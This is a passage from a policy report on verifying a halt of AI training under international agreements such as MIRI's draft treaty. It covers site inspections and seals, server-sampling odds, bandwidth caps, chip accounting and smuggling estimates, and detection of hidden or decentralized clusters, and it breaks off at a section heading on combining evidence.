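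In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that such a system would be "trustless". Each state would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. He also argues that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once technology, leaders or the balance of power have changed. Expiring licenses partly answer this, because a state that left would lose its renewals and its licensed chips would stop working. But the plan seeks to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Friedman notes that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

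## Inspecting a site and keeping it shut

A verifier that can send inspectors into a data center needs to rely less on data from the chips. The inspectors can count the machines, watch electricians disconnect them, and leave seals and cameras behind.

### The first visit

Suppose an order requires the whole invented site to shut down. The inspectors start by comparing the building with its plans. They measure the rooms, look for doors and walls that the drawings don't show, and compare the transformers and cooling equipment with the declared load. At 16 accelerators per rack, the site needs 1,250 racks. If the building has wiring and cooling for 1,400, the operator has to explain why it has capacity for 150 more.

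Unrelated computers in the same rooms as AI chips make this harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks states to avoid housing AI chips with other hardware. It also requires a register of each large cluster's chips, listing their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. States would update the register at least every 90 days.

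The inspectors use such a register to count and identify the accelerators. They compare each accelerator's serial number with the register and with the identity that the chip signs electronically. A chip can sign only while it is running, so they have to do this before anyone cuts the power. They also search the storerooms, because the draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. If the register lists 2,500 servers and the inspectors find 2,496, the missing four could run two copies of the model.

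Next, the inspectors trace the power cables from the grid connection, generators and batteries to each panel and rack, and the network cables from the outside fiber to each server. A hidden radio could replace a network cable, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing groups of chips in Faraday cages, which block radio signals.

The operator's own electricians should disconnect the power while the inspectors watch, because a mistake could injure someone or damage equipment. The operator ends the jobs, places the last checkpoint in custody and shuts down the servers. The electricians then open the breakers and remove a section of cable at each of the 114 panels. Cameras, locks and fire alarms stay on a separate circuit with its own meter.

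The inspectors put numbered seals on the panels and photograph them. Sealing the front and back doors of every rack would bring the total to about 2,600. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Sealing only the panels would be cheaper, but someone could then connect a battery directly to a rack, so cameras would have to cover the aisles.

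Finally, the inspectors return without warning. A seal makes each visit more useful because it can show an inspector who arrives on Friday that someone opened a panel on Tuesday, though it doesn't show what the servers did in between.

The draft treaty provides for continuous verification at declared sites and "challenge inspections" at suspicious ones. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. Twenty-four hours is enough time to end a job and erase a disk, but removing servers unnoticed would be hard. Challenge inspections would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

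### How many servers to check

Inspectors who return to a large site may not have time to check every server. Suppose the operator has restarted 125 of the 2,500 servers, and the inspectors check 60 at random. The first server they check has a 2,375 in 2,500 chance of being off. If it is off, the second has a 2,374 in 2,499 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives about a 4 or 5 percent chance that all 60 servers are off, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one running server.

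If only two servers are running, the same 60 checks will miss both with probability (2,440 × 2,439) / (2,500 × 2,499), or about 95 percent.

| Servers still running | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | About 95% | Just under 60 |
| 25 | 46% | About 280 |
| 2 | 5% | About 1,940 |

If each check takes five minutes, one inspector can do 60 in five hours. Ten inspectors would need about 16 hours to check 1,940 servers and about 21 to check all 2,500, so inspectors looking for a single private copy might as well check them all.

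The calculation assumes that the inspectors themselves choose which servers to check after they arrive, and that the operator can't react. But someone could switch off two servers while the inspectors are signing in at the gate. The team should therefore check the panel meter readings and camera recordings from the hours before its arrival, as well as the machines. If the site is supposed to be completely off, the meters are much better than sampling at detecting two running servers.

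### MIRI's power-off rule

Under MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, a Coalition Technical Body would oversee the methods of checking chips, which could include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work. If it concluded that these methods couldn't provide "sufficient assurance" that hardware was not doing prohibited work, the hardware would have to be powered off. Inspectors or other approved mechanisms would continually verify that it stayed off.

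Under the rule, a verifier only has to show that nobody can tell whether the operator is training a model, not that the operator is doing so. The rule also gives operators a reason to accept intrusive monitoring, since otherwise they earn nothing from their chips.

But the rule is expensive for people who use permitted services. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical site's accelerator time is worth $960,000 a day, or about $350 million a year. Customers might also depend on services that no other site has room to run.

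Scher and colleagues expect that verification would initially need either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay off until better technology is ready. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring mechanisms for chips would take two to five years to develop, but they hope that adding such mechanisms to existing, tracked chips would take only one or two. A shutdown that starts as a precaution could therefore last for years if the parties can't agree on inspectors.

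The technical body might also struggle to use the rule against a powerful country, because each member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. The United States or China could presumably veto an order to switch off its own data centers. The draft leaves the technical body to decide how much assurance is sufficient.

The rule makes most sense as a short-term default, applied to only part of a site where possible. If inspectors at the hypothetical site could monitor 500 servers well, the operator could keep those on and cut power to the other 2,000. The 500 servers could run 250 copies of a permitted model of the same size. Inspectors would have to watch them closely, because 500 servers could still complete a large training run in a couple of months.

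### How quickly an operator could reverse a halt

Inspectors can stop work at a site in several ways, some much easier to undo than others. The table shows estimates of how long the invented operator would need to bring back the 2,000 servers that were training its new model. The estimates assume eight fast network cables per server, 20 technicians who can each reconnect one cable every two minutes, five teams of electricians who can each restore a panel in two hours, and an operator that can reinstall 100 servers a day.

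| Grade of halt | Time to reverse | How reversal would show |
|---|---|---|
| Job stopped | Minutes | A new scheduler entry, higher power draw, new checkpoints |
| Network links removed | About 27 hours | Broken seals on network ports, technicians on camera |
| Power disconnected: breakers open | Under an hour | Broken seals, higher readings on the panel meters |
| Power disconnected: cable sections removed | About 36 hours | Broken seals, electricians on camera, then higher meter readings |
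| Chips taken away | About 20 days | Missing chips at the guarded store, trucks, racks filling up |

Cutting the power stops both large training runs and private copies of the model. Removing the fast links between servers prevents a large training run, but the operator could still connect two servers to each other and keep a private copy running on them. However, cutting the power is easier to reverse than removing the links if the inspectors only open the breakers.

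The delay matters most when a run is nearly finished. If the halted run was 99 percent complete, the 16,000 accelerators could finish it in a little over four hours. If the job had only been stopped, the verifier would have to notice a restart within that time. If the electricians had also removed the cable sections, the verifier would have about 40 hours, and by visiting just once a day should discover the work before the run was complete.

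Taking the chips away gives the longest warning, but the verifier then has to guard a warehouse of valuable hardware. The draft treaty would help track the chips by requiring states to announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead, get it approved and let inspectors observe it. Destroying the chips would make a restart even slower. Scher and colleagues say rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more if countries decommissioned their existing chips and the supply chain. They prefer to keep the chips, because they think monitoring can work and want people to go on using safe AI.

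### Links fast enough for serving

An operator may be allowed to keep serving a model as long as it doesn't train a new one. The inspectors could then slow the links between groups of chips instead of removing them, because serving needs far less traffic between groups than training does.

Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 chips. Ordinary training requires each group to send and receive about 131 GB a second in each direction. Serving requires about 85 KB a second of incoming text, roughly 1.5 million times less. If a cheating operator could compress the corrections by a factor of 100 and exchange them a hundredth as often, training would still need about 13 MB a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB a second, which is enough for serving but about 100 times too slow for this compressed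 training.

The same compression would shrink each exchange of corrections at the invented site from 2 TB to 20 GB. Sending 20 GB would take about 44 hours at the suggested limit. Even with one exchange every 100 steps, the 18-day run would take about 21 years.

Inspectors could check the limit by examining the networking equipment, watching it with cameras and looking for hidden connections. They wouldn't need to see any code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

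They also admit several drawbacks. Loading the Llama model over such a slow link would take about 75 days, and loading the invented operator's 1 TB model would take 93 days. They therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use that window to exchange corrections, since sending 2 TB takes only 40 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. But each group would have to train alone for about 46,000 steps between windows. In one experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, a small language model trained well with 500 steps between exchanges, so 46,000 is probably far too many for present methods.

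The limit might also block services that produce images, audio or video, because these outputs are much larger than text. It would have to change as training methods improved. For example, splitting a model's layers among groups of chips narrows the gap between training and serving traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training would then need at least 1,000 times as much traffic as serving, before any compression, compared with 1.5 million times for ordinary training. If most of the computation in a future training run went into generating practice data, as it already does in much of reinforcement learning, the limit would hardly slow that part down.

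A single group of 128 chips can also train without using the slow links. At the assumed speed, it could complete a run of 10^22 operations in a little over two days. The limit is therefore suitable for an order against large training runs, but not for one against fine-tuning.

A country that leaves an agreement can easily restore the fast connections. Scher and Thiergart see this as a weakness but also a benefit, because governments can lift the limit once large training runs are safe. Manufacturers could make the limit more permanent by building chips that connect only to a fixed set of other chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such fixed sets in their proposal for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but they acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, aren't ready to deploy.

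### Plutonium reactors that had to stay shut

Russia and the United States have already had to convince each other that large machines would stay off. In the *U.S.-Russian Agreement on Cooperation Regarding Plutonium Production Reactors*, signed on September 23, 1997, they agreed not to restart 24 reactors that were already shut down. These were all 14 of the American plutonium production reactors, which had been shut down by 1989, and 10 of Russia's 13.

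Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) reprints the White House fact sheet on the agreement. Monitors from the two countries were to install "seals or other monitoring equipment" on the shut-down reactors, so that nobody could restart one undetected, and check the equipment "periodically". The fact sheet does not specify which reactor parts the monitors would seal or how many times a year they would visit. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) ran the monitoring with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*. A joint commission handled disputes.

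The three reactors that were still running needed more complicated checks. Russia was supposed to convert them by 2000 so that they no longer produced weapons-grade plutonium. American monitors would then measure random samples of fresh fuel and install devices to detect unscheduled removal of used fuel. They would also check the seals on containers of recently produced plutonium and measure the contents of some at random. With reactors, as with AI, checking that a machine is used only in permitted ways takes more measurements than checking that it is off.

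Russia kept those three reactors running because they supplied heat and electricity to Siberian cities. The two governments had signed the *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors* (1994), but Russia never let it take effect because the region had no replacement for the energy. The United States later paid for two fossil-fuel plants to replace the reactors. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, reported that coordinating the 17 organizations involved had led to delays. When the Arms Control Association published *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed*, only the reactor near Zheleznogorsk was still running, and it was due to close by 2010.

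A government that wants to power off a data center could face the same problem if hospitals or public services depend on it. Arranging replacement services before the inspectors arrive would help.

The comparison between reactors and computers is weaker for keeping a site shut. The 24 reactors were huge, and both sides knew where they were. The invented site alone has 20,000 accelerators, and a technician can wheel a server out of the building. A reactor also needs fuel and produces a lot of heat, whereas two servers use little power.

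Monitors also had more time to respond to a reactor restart. The three operating reactors could together make an estimated 1.5 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium a year, or about 40 kg a month each, according to a separate White House fact sheet on converting them. If one of the closed reactors had restarted and run at that rate, monitors who returned after a month would have had about 40 kg to look for. Its operators would also have had to extract the plutonium from the used fuel in a chemical plant. In the same month, the invented site could complete two training runs of 10^25 operations and send the weights abroad in minutes. A data center therefore needs cameras and meters that raise an alarm within hours, while occasional visits may be enough for a reactor.

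### Protecting trade secrets

Just by walking through a data center, inspectors could learn things that would help a competitor, such as the number of accelerators, the network layout and the cooling system's design. If they can also read code or copy files, they could take the model's weights.

At a site that is supposed to be off, inspectors don't need any of that access. They can count machines, read meters and examine seals without opening a file. The operator can escort them along an agreed route, cover irrelevant equipment, and provide cameras and instruments that both sides have already checked. Inspectors of former missile factories under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty worked under stricter limits. They could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a factory, but they couldn't go inside the vehicles or the factory.

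Covering equipment creates places to hide things. If the operator kept inspectors away from 1 percent of the servers, those 25 servers would have room for 12 private copies of the model. The inspectors should therefore limit how many racks the operator can cover, choose some of the covered racks to examine closely, and put a separate power meter on the rest.

Checking what a running site computes may require access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access while they record what permitted work looks like, then relying on outside measurements. The inspectors might have to live at the site and accept limits on contact with their home country until the secrets they had learned were less valuable, which could take months or a couple of years. Few people would want that job, and the operator would still have to trust the inspectors after they went home.

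The MIRI draft uses milder restrictions. The country requesting a challenge inspection and the country being inspected would both have to approve the inspectors, who could share only information relevant to the agreement. Inspectors approving a permitted training run could not take data or storage devices away. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

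However, the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. Each government would therefore receive the declarations and inspection results of the other country's companies. Scher and colleagues want this so that each country can reach its own conclusions, and a state that distrusts the technical body would probably insist on it. The safest way to protect a secret under this rule is to keep it out of the inspection report. For a powered-off site, the report could list the serial numbers, seals and meter readings, and leave out photographs of the network and any description of the site's past work.

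A political agreement to allow inspections doesn't guarantee access in practice. According to the Acronym Institute's *US-Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdown Agreement*, American and Russian officials had to sign further agreements in July 2003, almost six years after the plutonium agreement, so that work on closing the last reactors could begin in two traditionally closed cities. An AI operator could finish many training runs during a delay like that, so the parties to an AI agreement would need to settle visas, approved inspectors, permitted instruments and rules for handling secrets before anyone orders a halt.

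## Searching for work moved to other chips and sites

Confirming that one data center is off doesn't tell inspectors what the operator's other computers are doing. To continue a halted run elsewhere, the operator needs its training code, its data and the last checkpoint. The invented operator's checkpoint is about 10 TB, which takes a little over two hours to send over a 10 Gbit/s link. The operator also needs accelerators, which are much harder to move or replace, so inspectors searching for relocated work mostly look for chips.

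### Where the run could go

| Route | What the operator needs | Where a verifier can look |
|---|---|---|
| Another declared site | Spare accelerators and a false description of the job | That site's records, chip readings and meters |
| Rented cloud capacity | Money and a customer account | Cloud companies' customer and usage records |
| An undeclared cluster | Chips that nobody has traced, a building and power | Chip sales, power records, satellite images, staff |
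| Another country | A government that allows or overlooks the work | Customs records, foreign cloud companies, intelligence |
| Many small sites joined over the internet | Chips at each site and software that tolerates slow links | Chip sales, network traffic, informants |

Renting is the cheapest way to get chips for a short time. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 accelerators cost $1.44 million for 30 days, while buying them at $40,000 each would cost $40 million, excluding the building and electricity. But renting also involves contracts with and payments to another company, whose staff could serve as witnesses.

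An operator can combine these routes, for example by renting several small clusters abroad, so a verifier that has closed one route can't assume it has closed the others.

### What 1,000 hidden accelerators can do

Suppose the invented operator has 1,000 accelerators at a site it never declared. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they complete about 10^24 operations in 30 days. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take these accelerators about 40 years. Even the operator's run of 10^25 operations would take them more than nine months from scratch.

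But the operator may not need to start from scratch. The hidden cluster could finish the halted run in 29 days if it was 90 percent complete, or in three days if it was 99 percent complete. Fine-tuning can take even less time. Training a trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, which the cluster could do in just over four hours. Reinforcement learning runs vary widely in how much compute they need, but some are also small enough for a cluster of this size.

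Whether such a cluster matters therefore depends on the limit in the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in several proposals. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and post-training (including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) above 10^23. The hidden cluster could reach the training limit in 29 days and the post-training limit in under three days. Two other proposals ban only runs above 10^27 operations, which the cluster would take 79 years to reach.

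The same cluster also becomes more useful as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations to train would need about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, which would take the hidden cluster roughly a month. An operator can only use improvements it knows about, so restrictions on research could slow these gains.

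### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting follows each accelerator from the factory to the rack. The verifier records its serial number when it leaves the packaging plant, then every sale and shipment, and finally its location. Suppose an operator's suppliers report selling it 21,200 accelerators, but its register lists 20,000 and inspectors have certified that another 200 were destroyed. The operator has to explain where the other 1,000 are.

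The method works best at the start of the supply chain, where there are few companies to watch. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because more than 80 percent of data-center power was going to non-AI computing when they wrote, so much of a search for suspicious data centers would be wasted on buildings without AI chips.

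Nobody has kept a complete public register of the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known, since Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

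The totals have large errors too. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had miscounted some of Oracle's chips and inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100), or 5 percent. That error is 50 times the size of the invented site. A government with access to manufacturers' sales records should be able to count much more accurately.

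Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If the total computing power of all AI chips grew at the same rate, chips sold before tracking began would still provide about 16 percent of the total after two years, more than enough for a hidden cluster.

### Chips that have already gone missing

The best evidence on how many chips can escape tracking comes from smuggling to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, enough to fill 33 sites the size of the invented site.

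Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China by combining two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on the Chinese resale market. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases represent 10 to 80 percent of the total, with a middle value of about 25 percent.

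Chip accounting can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could fill 50 hidden clusters of 1,000. They may not all have gone to China. Investigators can use a gap like this to decide where to start asking questions, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

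Customs records can reveal similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In an earlier study, the think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data was probably unreliable.

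These figures don't measure how many chips China could hide from a treaty verifier. A chip missing from American records may be in a data center that Chinese officials would declare under an agreement. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. A Chinese developer could therefore move a run to another country without smuggling chips.

### Checking location by signal delay

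A chip can move after inspectors have registered it, so some proposals would time the chip's reply during attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away by fiber. Measurements from several servers can narrow down its location.

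The operator can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it's far away. It is also better at identifying a country than a building. Moving a chip 50 km would add at most half a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location. A chip that is switched off won't reply, so inspectors would have to follow up on missing replies.

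Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave their highest grade for readiness to tracking shipments and inspecting data centers. They gave their lowest to location tracking built into chips, meaning it lacked even working prototypes. Nvidia may be more optimistic about this kind of tracking. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported Congressman Bill Foster's account that company representatives had told him they could implement the tracking required by a proposed law, the Chip Security Act. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

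The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules. Exporters could instead comply through methods such as inspections or company attestations. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones.

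Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. The March version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it wouldn't help a verifier find an American operator's hidden cluster in the United States.

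### Splitting a run among cloud accounts

An operator that rents chips may try to divide a run so that no single job looks large enough to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks. The operator could run the pieces one after another, run them at the same time from different accounts, or disguise them as other work.

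In one proposed test, each cloud company measures a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. The company labels the job "training" if all three are above set thresholds and "potentially training" if only one or two are. Each customer's labeled jobs are then added up, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, the customer is inspected.

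Seferis and Fist give several reasons to expect this search to work. Splitting a run into consecutive pieces doesn't reduce the computation it needs. Disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the work that training requires. Parallel pieces normally have to exchange corrections, and even a thousandfold reduction in that traffic would leave a lot to detect, about 46 TB a day for the invented run.

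They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs. Such sharing exists only in part and would require cooperation between countries. An operator could also keep its jobs from being added together by renting through several front companies, unless the identity checks linked those companies. The paper supports its case by reasoning about each scenario and gives no measured detection rate.

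The total includes only jobs that a cloud company has recognized as possible training. Suppose an operator splits a run of 10^25 operations equally among four companies, and one fails to label its part. The total is then 7.5 × 10^24, below a limit of 10^25. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of recognizing its part, the verifier has only a 66 percent chance of seeing the full total.

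Seferis and Fist reduce this risk by flagging any job that exceeds even one threshold. This causes more false alarms from large customers doing permitted work, which Seferis and Fist accept because few customers can afford frontier training. That reasoning is weaker for an order that also covers small runs. For a reporting limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest a job threshold of about 10^24 and a speed limit that would stretch a frontier run to at least three years. That speed limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, more than twice the speed of 1,000 rented accelerators. To catch the last part of a halted run, the verifier would have to lower the thresholds and investigate many more ordinary customers.

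The method would also fail if the pieces could train almost independently. In one experiment that Seferis and Fist cite, researchers trained parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them afterwards, but the model was far smaller than a frontier one.

### Models trained across distant sites

Large companies already train models across several data centers. Google trained its early Gemini models this way over its own fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer might spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

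Ordinary internet connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train if the sites exchanged full corrections after every batch. Newer methods avoid this by exchanging updates much less often. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published one such method for distant data centers. It needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

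Covenant-72B, presented in March 2026 (Lidin and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*), is the largest training run over the internet with enough published detail to estimate its computation. According to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*, more than 70 independent participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which the hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators could do in two weeks. The largest published estimate for any training run is about a thousand times higher.

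Orion-100B, from June 2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that its developers used 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centers and reached about 65 percent of the speed of centralized training. Even at full rated speed, 48 A100s would take about a year to perform as many operations as Covenant-72B's training did, so Orion-100B is better evidence that a large model can be split across sites than that a small network can fully train one. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a third model, the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B, in 40 days. That run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations.

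*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a training run "distributed" if one party coordinates it across distant sites and "decentralised" if members of a community contribute chips without a central coordinator. The difference matters for detection because a verifier can join an open network, which has to recruit participants. A secretive operator that owns or rents all the chips has no need to recruit.

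### Exempting small clusters

MIRI's draft treaty would require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how an operator could exploit this exemption. Sixty-three clusters of 16 accelerators would together be about as large as the hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that spreading a run over eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of its computing power, and that a run over 10,000 sites might need six times as many operations. If the loss for 63 sites is between these, the clusters would take between six weeks and six months to do the equivalent of a centralized run of 10^24 operations.

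*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that operators could use such clusters to train models above the draft treaty's limit fairly quickly, and recommends countermeasures. Covenant-72B's participants would not have qualified for the exemption, because each had to provide eight B200 GPUs, equivalent to about 18 to 20 H100s. Orion-100B's participants needed only one A100 each, well below the exemption's limit.

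*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. That would restrict methods like Covenant-72B's, in which every participant holds the whole model. It would probably restrict the methods used for Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B less, because their developers split the model among the participants. Regulators could also lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to track the chips of many more universities and small companies.

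Internet providers could look for the regular data exchanges of a distributed run, though *The Closing Window* warns that a skilled operator might avoid detection. Participants training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Because runs can communicate this rarely, intelligence agencies may be better placed than internet providers to find a covert one.

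Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in March 2025 that secret sites would still be too large to hide and would need conspicuous new fiber links. This argument still holds up well for frontier pre-training, but later runs have shown that smaller models don't need special fiber. An exemption for 16 H100s looks tolerable if an order covers only the largest runs. It is too generous if the order also covers fine-tuning or a run that was nearly finished when it stopped, because the operator might not need to link any clusters.

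### What satellites and power records miss

Large data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* reports one test in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

| Accelerators | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | How well satellites can find the site |
|---|---|---|---|
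| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Usually found; the classifier missed none above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poorly; the classifier missed sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container | Nothing distinguishes it |

The invented site would be easy to find, but the hidden cluster probably wouldn't be, because it would draw only about 1.2 MW at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s. That is as much as one of the sites the classifier missed. But the 10 MW boundary comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

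Even larger sites might go undetected if they are deliberately hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but the host country can refuse overflights. Small clusters are also hard to identify in thermal images, because a 1.2 MW cluster gives off about as much heat as other buildings that use similar amounts of power. Thermal images are more useful for checking whether a known data center has restarted.

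An operator might also put the computers out of view of cameras, for example under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines thermal, acoustic and visual ways to find such sites. It is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed for frontier training.

Utility records can help locate data centers if the power company cooperates. A data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do factories, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Worldwide, there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigating every steady 10 MW load would be laborious but possible. At 1 MW there are far more candidates. An operator with its own generator may not appear in the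 records.

Building permits and company documents help confirm what satellite images suggest. Epoch AI used all three to build its catalog of large data centers. But a small cluster in an existing warehouse may involve no new construction to record. Orders for transformers or cooling equipment could provide a lead, especially if the buyer has no obvious use for them, but thousands of ordinary businesses buy similar equipment.

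### People who know about the site

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, each of which could reveal a hidden data center. They regard satellite images and public records as weaker supplements. People can explain the purpose of a building that looks ordinary in satellite images.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 98 percent if 200 people know and 33 percent if 20 do. Real decisions to report aren't independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and an operator would choose its most trusted staff for a small site. A distributed run might need few people at each location, but someone still has to buy the chips, rent the space and keep the equipment working.

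Interviewers can question suppliers, electricians and former employees as well as the researchers, and compare their accounts with the chip records. If the hypothetical operator says it resold the missing 1,000 accelerators, the supposed buyer should be able to show them to an inspector.

Money and legal protection may persuade more people to come forward. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which still needed approval from the House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) reports that it would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports and require credible reports to be investigated within 60 days. It covers illegal chip exports, not secret training, so a verifier enforcing a halt would need a similar program of its own. That program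 would need faster investigations, since the hidden cluster could finish a nearly complete run in three days.

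## Combining the evidence into a finding

A verifier ends up with logs, meter readings, interview notes and perhaps a tip from an informant. Each can fail to show a violation, and most can also suggest one that never happened. Someone has to work out how much doubt they together remove.

### How far a clean test lowers the odds

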